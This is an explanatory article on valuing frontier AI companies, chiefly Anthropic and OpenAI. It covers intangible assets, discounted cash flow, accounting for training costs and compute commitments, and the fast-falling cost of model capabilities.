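# Valuing AI companies whose main assets are weights, data and talent

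## What does a frontier AI company own, and how is any company valued?

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current technology and sells access to them. The two best-known companies that do little else are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google trains comparable models within a much larger business, so its share price also reflects search advertising and cloud computing.

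Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) put its value at $1.6 trillion after the first two days of trading. OpenAI is still private. It reportedly raised $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). By December it was struggling to close a $20 billion round, according to Landymore (2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*), citing the *Financial Times*.

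Most of that value comes from intangible assets, which are things without physical form that help a company earn income, such as software, data and know-how. Land, buildings and machines account for little of the value.

### What the companies sell

Frontier AI companies mainly sell access to their models. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, counts subscriptions, seats that businesses buy for their staff, and use through an API as forms of access. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The customer pays by the amount of text processed, measured in tokens, which are fragments of text about the length of a short word.

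OpenAI has a very large consumer audience and a growing business one. ChatGPT had more than 9 million paying business users in February 2026, and 1.6 million people a week used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Anthropic depends more on business customers. According to its amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, and about 250 of them had brought in more than $10 million (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models and also supply it with computers (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026).

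Anthropic and OpenAI both hope to sell more than access to their models. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic wants Claude to become millions of autonomous workers that handle assignments lasting weeks. OpenAI could earn income from licensing and payment by results, which its finance chief has proposed, and from returns on its stake in Thrive Holdings, according to Peterson.

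### The assets that earn the income

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A large model has many billions of them, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. Training data include text, code and images from the web, licensed collections, answers that hired experts write and grade, and records of how customers use the product.

A frontier AI company also depends on its staff. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Its revenue for the quarter ending that month was $16.96 billion, or about $3.2 million per employee. Employees' share options and other equity awards were worth nearly $250 billion at the IPO price, which gives some idea of what it costs to attract and keep them. Much of their know-how is not written down, such as which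 training runs failed and why, how to keep a huge cluster of chips working together for weeks, and which data to leave out. The company owns the code its employees write, but it does not own the employees, who can resign.

Customer relationships are an asset too. A business that has built a model into its software and put it through a security review has reasons to stay, even when a rival's model is slightly better. Outsiders can't easily tell how strong these ties are. According to Reuters, as cited by Peterson, many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract.

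Compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs the models, is the only physical item here, and frontier companies rent much of it. Rijo reported that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with payments spread over roughly two decades. These contracts secure the machines the company needs to earn revenue, but it must pay even if the revenue does not come. Committing to too little compute in advance is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. OpenAI gets some of its capital from its suppliers. Amazon put up $50 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia $30 billion of the $110 billion in funding that OpenAI announced in February 2026.

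### Four traits of intangible assets

Economists commonly name four traits that set intangible assets apart from machines and buildings.

The cost of weights, data and talent is largely sunk, meaning the owner cannot recover most of it through a sale. While a failed airline can sell its aircraft, a failed AI company could offer weights that newer models may already have overtaken and data prepared for its own methods. It could not sell its staff, and it would lose what it had spent on recruiting and training them when they left.

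A frontier AI company can make more use of its weights, data and research methods without using them up. The same weights can serve a thousand customers or a hundred million, the same data can train many models, and a method that one researcher works out can go into every later training run, even though the researcher's own hours are limited. But every answer takes computing time, so expanding costs the company more than it costs a seller of ordinary software, who can supply another copy for almost nothing.

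The benefits of weights, data and talent can leak to others. Competitors can train cheaper models on a strong model's answers, and a thief who copied the weights would have the whole model. Much training data comes from the public web, where any rival can collect it, and employees take what they know to their next job. This leakage tends to help the public through lower prices and faster progress, but it reduces the profit of the company that paid for the work.

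Finally, an intangible asset is often worth more when combined with other assets. Weights earn nothing without compute to run them, data are worth more when a company has people who know how to use them, and a good researcher gets more done with plentiful data and compute. Somebody else may own the assets a company lacks. Peterson draws here on the economist David Teece, who argued in 1986 that the profit from an invention can go to the owners of whatever is needed to bring it to market, such as factories or distribution networks. Value capture is the part of a technology's benefits that its supplier keeps as profit. If a model helps find a successful drug, for example, its maker might collect a share of the sales, or it might collect only the ordinary fee for using the model while the pharmaceutical company keeps the rest.

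These assets are hard to price one by one because few appear in the accounts, there is no resale market for frontier weights, and a price for the data without the staff would mean little. Investors value the company as a whole, based on the cash it may eventually bring them.

### Value as discounted cash flow

An AI company, like any other business, is worth the cash it will yield to its owners, with later cash counting for less. The relevant measure is free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment. Reported profit can differ widely from free cash flow. For example, Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme.

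The discount rate is the yearly rate at which an investor marks future cash down to today's value. It pays for waiting and for risk, so a company that may fail gets a higher rate than a safe government bond. With a discount rate *r*, cash that arrives in *t* years has this value today:

value today = cash ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

A payment of 100 in ten years is worth about 25 now at a discount rate of 15%, and about 39 at 10%. The business is worth the sum of these present values over all future years.

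Nobody can forecast every future year separately. Analysts typically work out five or ten years in detail and then add a terminal value, one figure for all the cash flows after that. A common method assumes that free cash flow grows for ever at a constant rate *g*, which has to be lower than *r*, or the sum would be infinite. Seen from the last year of the forecast, the later cash is then worth:

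terminal value = last year's cash × (1 + *g*) ÷ (*r* − *g*)

Take a company with a free cash flow of 100 in year ten, growing by 2% a year after that.

| | Discount rate 15% | Discount rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in year eleven | 102 | 102 |
| Divided by *r* − *g* | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Value, at the end of year ten, of all later cash | 785 | 1,275 |
| Divided by ten years of discounting | 4.05 | 2.59 |
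| Value today of all later cash | 194 | 492 |

The business is identical in both columns, but the second value is two and a half times the first because its discount rate is lower, and the rate affects the calculation twice. The lower rate makes the endless series worth about 1.6 times as much in year ten, and it makes money received in year ten worth more today by about the same factor.

For a young company, this distant cash is most of the value, because the early years bring in little or lose money. Suppose the company in the table breaks even for five years, and its free cash flow then rises by 20 a year to reach 100 in year ten. At a discount rate of 15%, the first ten years are worth about 91 today and everything later is worth 194, or 68% of the total. At 10%, the later years make up 79%. Losses in the first five years would raise these shares. For a mature company whose cash flow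 already grows by a steady 2%, only about 30% of the value lies beyond year ten at a rate of 15%.

OpenAI and Anthropic are firmly in the first group. Peterson modelled both with a 15% discount rate, ten years of rapid growth and cash margins that start below zero. In that model, about three quarters of the value came from cash flows after year ten, which for someone buying in 2026 means from 2037 onwards.

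In a reverse valuation, the analyst runs the same arithmetic backwards, taking the price as given and solving for the revenue or profit that would justify it.

The value of a company's shares is the value of its operations plus its cash minus its debts. Private companies usually announce a post-money valuation, which is the company value implied by the share price in a funding round, including the new money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, so its post-money valuation was $852 billion.

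### Multiples, run rates and gross margin

A full forecast needs many assumptions, so investors often use a multiple instead, which is a company's value divided by a yearly figure such as revenue or earnings. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation was 35.5 times its annualised revenue at the time, by Peterson's calculation. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation when it raised money in May 2026 was at most about 20.5 times its annualised revenue.

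Every multiple depends on a forecast. At the end of year ten, the company in the table is worth 7.8 times that year's free cash flow at a discount rate of 15%, and 12.75 times at 10%. If a quarter of its revenue becomes free cash flow, it is worth about 2 times revenue at the 15% rate and 3.2 times at 10%. Even if all its revenue became free cash flow, it would be worth less than 20 times revenue at either rate. Multiples of 20 or 35 times revenue make sense only for buyers who expect revenue to grow many times over.

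The revenue figure in such a ratio is often a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Multiplying Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 by four gives a run rate of about $68 billion, while its actual revenue over the first nine months of the year was about $33 billion. For a company growing this fast, the run rate is the better guide to its present size. But it assumes that revenue will stay at the level of the latest month or quarter, and the company chooses which period to scale and what to count as revenue. In September 2026 OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before, according to Landymore. Differences in accounting also make companies harder to compare. When a cloud provider resells a model, one developer may record the customer's whole payment as revenue and another only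 its own share, a difference Peterson could not correct for from public information.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. For a frontier AI company, that cost is mainly the compute used to answer customers' requests. Research and the training of new models are separate costs. Imagine a company with revenue of 100 that spends 40 on serving customers, 50 on research and training, and 20 on sales and administration. Its gross margin is 60%, and it loses 10. If revenue doubled at the same gross margin and the other costs stayed the same, it would earn 50. A high gross margin is a reason to accept losses during fast growth, provided that the other costs eventually grow more slowly than revenue. It is far from certain that training costs will, because a company that stops paying for new models may soon lose its customers to one that continues.

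## Why do the accounts leave out most of what these companies own?

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. The flotation added about $79 billion before fees, based on the 956 million shares and $83 price that Anthropic (2026) announced. Together these make up about an eighth of the company's $1.6 trillion market value. Most of the rest is intangible, and accounting rules keep nearly all of it off the balance sheet, the list of what a company owns and owes.

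Accounting rules determine whether a company expenses or capitalises a cost. Expensing a cost means charging it against profit at once. Capitalising it means recording it as an asset and charging it against profit over the asset's life. These yearly charges are called amortisation, or depreciation for physical assets.

### Built or bought

US companies follow the rules of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Most other countries use international standards, under which development work is somewhat more likely to count as an asset.

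| Spending | US rules | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Expense | Expense |
| Training a novel model | Expense, as research and development | Expense until the company can show that the model will work and pay |
| Writing software for the company's own use | Expense early planning, capitalise most later coding and testing | Capitalise once the project passes the same test |
| Data bought under a long licence | Capitalise, unless the data suit only one research project | Capitalise |
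| Data gathered in-house | Expense, in most cases | Expense, in most cases |
| Staff pay | Expense, except for time spent building capitalised software | Much the same |
| Chips and buildings | Capitalise | Capitalise |
| A model acquired with a whole company | Capitalise at its estimated market value | Capitalise at its estimated market value |

The United States has required companies to expense research and development since the mid-1970s, mainly because nobody can tell at the time which projects will make money. The international standard on intangible assets, IAS 38, separates research from development and requires a company to capitalise development costs once it meets six conditions, including that the product is technically feasible, will probably bring in money and has a cost the company can measure reliably. A frontier training run rarely meets these conditions early, because the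 developer learns how good the model is from tests during and after training, when it has already spent most of the money. IAS 38 does not allow a company to turn past expenses into an asset later.

An acquisition removes much of this difficulty. Suppose a company spends 100 on a model and expenses it all, so its accounts value the model at zero. A rival then buys the whole company for 1,000. The buyer might record 600 for the model, 150 for customer relationships and 250 for goodwill, which is the part of the price that it cannot assign to any separate asset. The same weights can now be recorded as an asset because independent parties have agreed on a price, and the buyer's willingness to pay it is evidence that it expects a return. The staff are still not recorded as a separate asset, because the company does not control them, so their value is included in goodwill.

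US practice makes an exception when a buyer acquires an unfinished research project without a functioning business around it and the project has no other use. The buyer then expenses the price immediately.

Recent changes to the US rules on software are unlikely to bring much more of what these companies own into the accounts. When customers use a program over the internet and never receive a copy, as with Claude or ChatGPT, the program generally counts as internal-use software. Under the existing rules, as Deloitte explains, a company must start capitalising such software when the preliminary stage of the project ends. In September 2025 the FASB abolished the stages, because programmers no longer work through them in order. Under the new rule, described in RSM's *FASB modernizes the accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025), a company capitalises costs once managers have committed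 the funding and completion is probable. Completion is not probable while the software depends on novel or unproven features that coding and testing have not yet settled, as is the case in most frontier training. The change takes effect for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, according to KPMG's *FASB issues final ASU on software cost accounting* (2026), and does not affect the rules for software sold to outside users, as Schneider Downs' *Accounting Standards Update 2025-06* notes.

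Anthropic appears to expense its large training runs rather than capitalise them, judging by the figures in its October 2026 prospectus. Franzen reports compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.95 billion for the first half of the year, and the research firm Sacra notes that this line covers more than answering customers' queries. Tully puts capital spending over the same six months at only $482 million. If Anthropic had capitalised the training runs, its recorded investment should have been far higher. Damodaran (2026), a finance professor at New York University who specialises in valuation, also found no substantial investment in compute in either the cash-flow statement or the balance sheet in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*.

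### A worked example

A hypothetical company spends 1, 3 and 9 on training in three successive years and then stops. Each model earns a gross profit of twice its training cost in the following year and nothing after that. The company has no other costs. If it capitalises training costs, it charges each model's full cost in the year the model earns its profit.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
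|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 13 |
| Gross profit from the previous year's model | 0 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 26 |
| Profit with expensing | −1 | −1 | −3 | 18 | 13 |
| Profit with capitalising | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 13 |

The cash and the total are the same in both cases, but in years two and three one set of accounts has growing losses and the other has growing profits.

A general formula shows where the gap comes from. Let *C* be last year's training cost, let each model earn *m* times its cost, and let training costs grow by a factor of *k* each year. Then this year's profit is:

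with expensing: (*m* − *k*) × *C*

with capitalising: (*m* − 1) × *C*

Here *m* is 2 and *k* is 3. With expensing, the company reports a loss every year as long as costs triple, even if every model earns twice what it cost to train. If training costs stay level, *k* is 1 and the two methods give the same profit. If costs shrink, expensing gives a higher profit. Expensing therefore distorts the profits of fast-growing companies most.

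Now suppose the third model earns only 4.5, half its cost. The last row of the next table adds a company that expects its models to earn for two years and spreads their cost over that period.

| Profit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With expensing | −1 | −1 | −3 | 4.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Capitalising over one year | 0 | 1 | 3 | −4.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Capitalising over two years | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −0.5 |

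If the company capitalises its spending, it reports its best profit so far in year three, the same year it spends 9 on a model that will return 4.5. The loss appears a year later. If the company has assumed a two-year life, most of the loss appears two years later, when the model no longer earns anything. Expensing does not reveal the bad model either, since the year-three loss would be 3 even if the model were excellent. But expensing leaves managers no asset whose cost they can put off charging.

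Companies must write down an asset when they no longer expect to recover its cost. If the managers saw the failure coming before they closed the books for year three, they would charge 4.5 at once and report a loss of 1.5 instead of a profit of 3. But US rules apply the write-down test to the smallest group of assets that brings in separate cash, and models that share customers, chips and software may all fall into one group. A failed model can then stay on the books at full cost because the group as a whole is doing well.

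Something similar happened at AOL, the American internet provider, in the 1990s. AOL recorded the cost of recruiting subscribers as an asset. Much of this money went on posting free disks to households. In 1995 it began spreading these costs over 24 months, a longer period than before. In October 1996 it stopped doing this and wrote off $385 million, more than all the profit it had ever reported.

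### Profitable models, loss-making companies

In an August 2025 interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei imagined a company that trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million in revenue from it in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion training a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. That year it spends $10 billion on a third. The company therefore loses $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025. Yet if each of the first two models were a separate business, each would have brought in twice what it cost to train.

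In the same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI would be very profitable if it did not have to pay for training. This is a weaker claim than Amodei's because it leaves out training costs, whereas Amodei counted each model's own training costs against it.

The arithmetic is right, and it shows that a fast-growing AI company can lose money even when its models are good investments. But Amodei used revenue figures and left out the cost of serving customers. At a gross margin of 50%, the $200 million of revenue leaves $100 million in gross profit, so the first model only breaks even.

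The result also depends on what counts as the cost of a model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of the models it sold. Suppose a model earns 6 after a final run that cost 2, while the experiments and failed runs behind it cost another 5. The model has made a profit of 4 if the company counts only the final run, but a loss of 1 if it counts everything. Some of that research will also help later models, so any division of its cost between models is partly arbitrary.

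Critics make the more basic objection that training the next model may be a cost of staying in business. In year three of the worked example, the company earns 6 and spends 9. If it could keep earning 6 a year by spending 3 a year on a fresh model, its underlying profit would be 3, and the other 6 of spending would be an optional investment in growth. If rivals are improving so fast that it must spend 9 just to keep its customers, the loss of 3 is real. The profit of 18 in year four comes from shutting down research, which leaves the company with nothing to sell in year five.

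No accounting method can separate these two kinds of spending, because the distinction depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's own account suggests that much of its spending is hard to avoid. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the company's plan is to have AI improve its successors, and the prospectus warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. Shareholders can receive cash only if the growth of training costs (*k*) falls below the return on each model (*m*) and customers keep paying enough to hold *m* up. Amodei's example shows that the models could be good investments, but it gives no reason to expect *k* to fall in time.

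### Estimating the missing assets

Economists who need a figure for the assets missing from balance sheets usually build one from past spending. Ryan Peters and Lucian Taylor set out the standard version in *Intangible Capital and the Investment-q Relation* (2017). They treat research and development as investment in a stock of knowledge that wears out at a constant rate:

*K*ₜ = (1 − *δ*) × *K*ₜ₋₁ + *R*ₜ

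*K*ₜ is the knowledge stock at the end of year *t*, *R*ₜ is that year's spending on research and development, and *δ* is the share of the stock that becomes obsolete each year. For *δ* they used US government estimates of 10% to 40%, depending on the industry, and 15% where no estimate existed. They built a second stock for what they call organisation capital, such as brands, staff skills and ways of working. Here they counted 30% of selling, general and administrative costs as investment, with a depreciation rate of 20%. They then added any intangible assets the company had bought and already recorded.

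The 30% was largely an assumption, and the depreciation rates came from economic models. In *Measuring Intangible Capital with Market Prices*, Michael Ewens, Peters and Sean Wang instead estimated both from acquisitions, where the buyer has to put values on the intangible assets it acquires. They collected these values from about 1,500 US acquisitions, adjusted for companies that had failed, and chose the rates that made accumulated past spending best match the values. They found that research loses about a third of its value each year on average, and about 46% at high-tech companies. The share of selling and administrative costs that counts as investment was a little over a quarter on average and about 44% in high tech.

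The choice of depreciation rate matters less while spending is rising fast than after it stops. If training costs are 1, 3 and 9 in successive years, the knowledge stock is 12.3 at a rate of 15% and 10.9 at a rate of 46%. The two figures are close because most of the stock comes from the final year's spending. If spending then stops, the stock two years later is 8.9 at the lower rate and 3.2 at the higher one.

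Even 46% may be too low for a frontier AI company. The acquisitions in that sample took place before the current generation of AI companies existed, and if a model earns revenue for only one year, the right rate for its weights is close to 100%. The method also measures spending, so a failed training run adds as much to the stock as a successful one. Before using the formula, an analyst would also have to split a compute bill like Anthropic's between research and serving customers. Moving a tenth of the first-half bill from one to the other changes the estimated investment by about $0.9 billion.

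### Should companies capitalise?

In *The End of Accounting* (2016), Baruch Lev and Feng Gu argue that company reports have become steadily less useful to investors since the 1950s, and that the treatment of intangibles is a main reason. Companies now create much of their value through research, software and brands, which accountants treat as expenses, like rent or electricity. As a result, a company that invests heavily for the future looks worse than one that relies on old products, and a company that buys its technology looks richer than one that invents it. Lev and Gu would capitalise intangible investments that produce identifiable benefits, and would have companies publish far more detail about these assets and their performance.

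*The role of intangible investment in predicting stock returns* (Li, 2025) compares US listed companies in 1963–1992 with those in 1993–2022, counting research and part of selling and administrative costs as intangible investment. Among technology companies, a group that includes the software industry code under which Anthropic is registered, intangible investment rose from 15.3% to 25.3% of assets, while the average reported return on shareholders' equity fell from 1.3% to −10.9%. At other companies, intangible investment rose only from 2.1% to 4.1% of assets, and the return on equity fell from 6.0% to 1.1%. Expensing explains part of the difference. Another part may be that more young, loss-making companies listed their shares in the later period, many of which would have lost money under any accounting rules.

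Stephen Penman, an accounting scholar at Columbia University, argues that an incomplete balance sheet is not a fault that needs correcting. In *Accounting for Intangible Assets: There Is Also an Income Statement* (2009), he argued that investors can learn what intangibles are worth from the profits they bring in. Investors can see from Coca-Cola's earnings, for example, that its brand is valuable, even without a balance-sheet value for it. In later work, Penman stressed that when an outlay may well come to nothing, recording it as an asset makes the balance sheet less reliable, and writing it off later distorts that year's profit. If the company expenses the outlay instead, it records no profit until customers have paid for something.

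Research does appear to be a riskier kind of investment. S. P. Kothari, Ted Laguerre and Andrew Leone found in 2002 that a dollar of research and development was followed by much more variable earnings than a dollar spent on plant and equipment. Managers would also have considerable freedom to decide when a project becomes an asset and how long it will last, and the AOL case shows how they can use that freedom. Li reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that share prices already reflect intangible investment however companies report it.

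For frontier AI companies, Penman's side is more convincing about the balance sheet. If models earn for only a year or two, capitalising would add perhaps one year's training costs to the assets of a company worth many times that amount. Lev and Gu are more convincing about disclosure. If a company published what it spends on final training runs, experiments and serving customers, along with the revenue from each generation of models, readers could capitalise costs themselves and choose their own depreciation rate.

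### Commitments that are not yet debts

The roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has agreed to pay for compute and infrastructure is also largely missing from its balance sheet. A contract to buy future services creates no recorded debt while neither side has done its part, and the company records the cost as the supplier delivers. A lease appears only in the notes to the accounts until the supplier makes the equipment available, when it goes onto the balance sheet as an asset and a matching debt. One equipment lease that Franzen describes commits Anthropic to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

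Many of these commitments are as binding as a loan. Tully counted seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion in the October prospectus and reported that $441 billion (70%) could not be cancelled. Damodaran therefore treats the commitments as a source of default risk.

The accounts also leave out the assets that come with these missing debts. A contract for compute at a fixed price is valuable if the market price rises and a burden if it falls. Such contracts were valuable in the third quarter of 2026, when short-term compute was very expensive. If better chips or weaker demand made compute cheap, the company would still be paying the fixed price while competitors rented at the new one.

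An analyst who values the company by its future cash flows should already have included the rent in the forecast, so subtracting the rental commitments as debt would count them twice. Much of the compute bill is fixed, so it would also be wrong to forecast slow revenue growth and assume that compute costs will shrink to match.

### An $80 billion loss that cost almost no cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which about $72.4 billion came from changes in the recorded value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. Its operating loss was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

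A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends a company 10 and may convert the loan into 1% of its shares, that right is worth 10 when the company is worth 1,000, and 30 when the company's value rises to 3,000. A company that carries its notes at their current value must then record a debt of 30 and a loss of 20, although no money has left the business. So Anthropic's reported loss was huge because investors now valued the company much more highly. In the next quarter, the notes again accounted for most of a $23.3 billion net loss, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

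The earlier shareholders gave up some value because the noteholders got their stake at what turned out to be a low price. This affects how the owners divide the company but doesn't change what it costs to run Claude. An analyst can account for it either by counting the shares that the notes convert into or by subtracting the notes as debt, but should not do both. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already.

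Even specialists can misread such accounts. Damodaran gave Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year as more than $8 billion, which is roughly the difference between $80 billion and $72 billion. Franzen's breakdown shows that a further $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments accounts for that difference. OpenAI's net loss is an equally poor guide to its running costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports, from accounts made public through the journalist Ed Zitron, that OpenAI lost $20.92 billion on its operations and $60.4 billion overall in 2025, so nearly $40 billion of the loss arose outside operations. OpenAI's operating loss was still far larger than Anthropic's, and adjusting for financing instruments does not remove it.

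US accounting rules treat pay in shares in the opposite way from convertible notes. They generally fix the cost of a share award at its value on the day the company grants it, and the company records that amount as an expense as the employee earns the award. The recorded cost stays the same even if the shares later rise tenfold. Most of the increase in the value of Anthropic employees' awards since they were granted will therefore never appear as an expense. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026 excludes even the share-award expense that the company did record, although shareholders bear that cost just as they bear the cost of salaries.

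## How long do weights, data and talent keep earning, and for whom?

If Anthropic's present models kept bringing in revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate of about $68 billion a year for one more year, and all of it were profit, that would equal about 4% of the company's $1.6 trillion market value. Shareholders are therefore paying mainly for models that nobody has trained yet. Those models will be worth little to shareholders if rivals catch up within weeks, or if the people who know how to build them take most of the profit as pay.

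### The falling price of a given capability

Strong weights are scarce because few companies can pay for the research behind them. Epoch AI concluded in March 2026 that final training runs account for only a minority of research and development compute at the publicly listed Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, as they do at OpenAI. A rival that steals the finished weights, or trains on the model's answers, avoids much of the research cost. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers to train their own models.

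Even without theft, a model's abilities soon become cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score over three years on five benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed scoring rule) in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

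The price of a new level of performance falls fastest at the start, by 66% a quarter, compared with 32% a quarter two years later. One explanation Roodman and Bye offer is that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive.

Developers make old capabilities cheaper by training small models to imitate large ones (distillation) and by serving customers more efficiently on better chips. Newer models also need fewer tokens to reach an answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost. It put the general trend at only a 5- to 10-fold reduction a year. It also warned that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work, so the price per benchmark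 point may fall faster than the price of the work customers want done.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall. It estimated how the list price per token changed across all the models on sale, holding capability constant, rather than following the cheapest model at a given score. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models entered the market, and the price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu also could not establish a fall in the price of a completed task, but his task data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they do not refute the 13-fold figure.

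A capability that costs 100 today would cost about 8 in a year at Epoch AI's rate and about 60 at Zhu's. Epoch AI's rate is closer to the savings available to a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's is closer to the general change in list prices.

Zhu also found that the price of an unchanged model falls by only about 7% a year. Sellers mostly keep the old model's price and release a better model at a similar price. Old weights therefore lose income mainly because customers move to newer models, and if the newer model comes from the same company, that company keeps the customers. Tabarrok (2026) argues on similar grounds in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading developers are also cutting the cost of any given level of performance.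 These cuts help a developer stay competitive, but they don't let it keep charging last year's price for the same capability.

Customers do pay a large premium for the newest models. In July 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, while Meta charged $4.25 for Muse Spark 1.1. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, explains the difference by the cost of failure. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p*, and costs the customer *F* in staff time when it fails, the expected cost of a finished task is:

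cost per finished task = (*c* + *F* × (1 − *p*)) ÷ *p*

Rolfes set *F* at $17, about ten minutes of an employee's time. An attempt with Opus costs $0.60, and at an assumed 90% success rate, a finished task costs $2.56. An attempt with Muse Spark costs about $0.13, but at an assumed 75% success rate, a finished task costs $5.83. The two would cost the same per finished task if Muse Spark succeeded 87.6% of the time, so a premium of this kind disappears once a cheaper rival comes within two or three percentage points of the leader's success rate.

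Rolfes also put the cost of serving a frontier model at $6 to $8 per million output tokens, which implies a gross margin of about 72% on Opus and a loss on Muse Spark. But he applied the same cost to every model. Small models are probably much cheaper to serve, so the estimated losses at the bottom of the market are doubtful.

### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

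The gaps between the leaders are also small. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 22-point gap means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time.

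Open-weight models lower prices more than another closed rival would, because any cloud company can offer them and competition among those companies pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Estimates of how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models vary by task.

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models | Published |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 3 months | October 2025 |
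| General capability | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

All four figures are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

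Benchmark lags may understate how far behind open models are in practice. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, especially when users keep bringing new kinds of problems. But by August 2026 the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Open models' prices vary widely. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest was about 90% cheaper.

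A model keeps earning after it loses first place, so seven weeks underestimates its working life. Many customers don't need the best model, and changing a working system takes effort. However, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) found that some IT departments avoid long commitments so that they can switch. For top-priced models, several months to a year seems a reasonable estimate.

### The cost of standing still

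If a model costs *C* to develop and earns for *L* years before it needs replacing, its owner must spend *C* ÷ *L* a year to keep a current model on sale. For example, a company might earn a gross profit of 20 a year and spend 6 to develop each model.

| Earning life of a model | Yearly spending on replacements | Left from a gross profit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3 | 17 |
| 12 months | 6 | 14 |
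| 6 months | 12 | 8 |
| 4 months | 18 | 2 |

Customers and prices are the same in every row, but when the earning life falls from a year to four months, the company loses six sevenths of the money left for other costs and shareholders.

The cost of training a model has also been growing about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If *C* grew at that rate, then after a year replacements at a four-month life would cost 63, and gross profit would have to more than triple to cover them.

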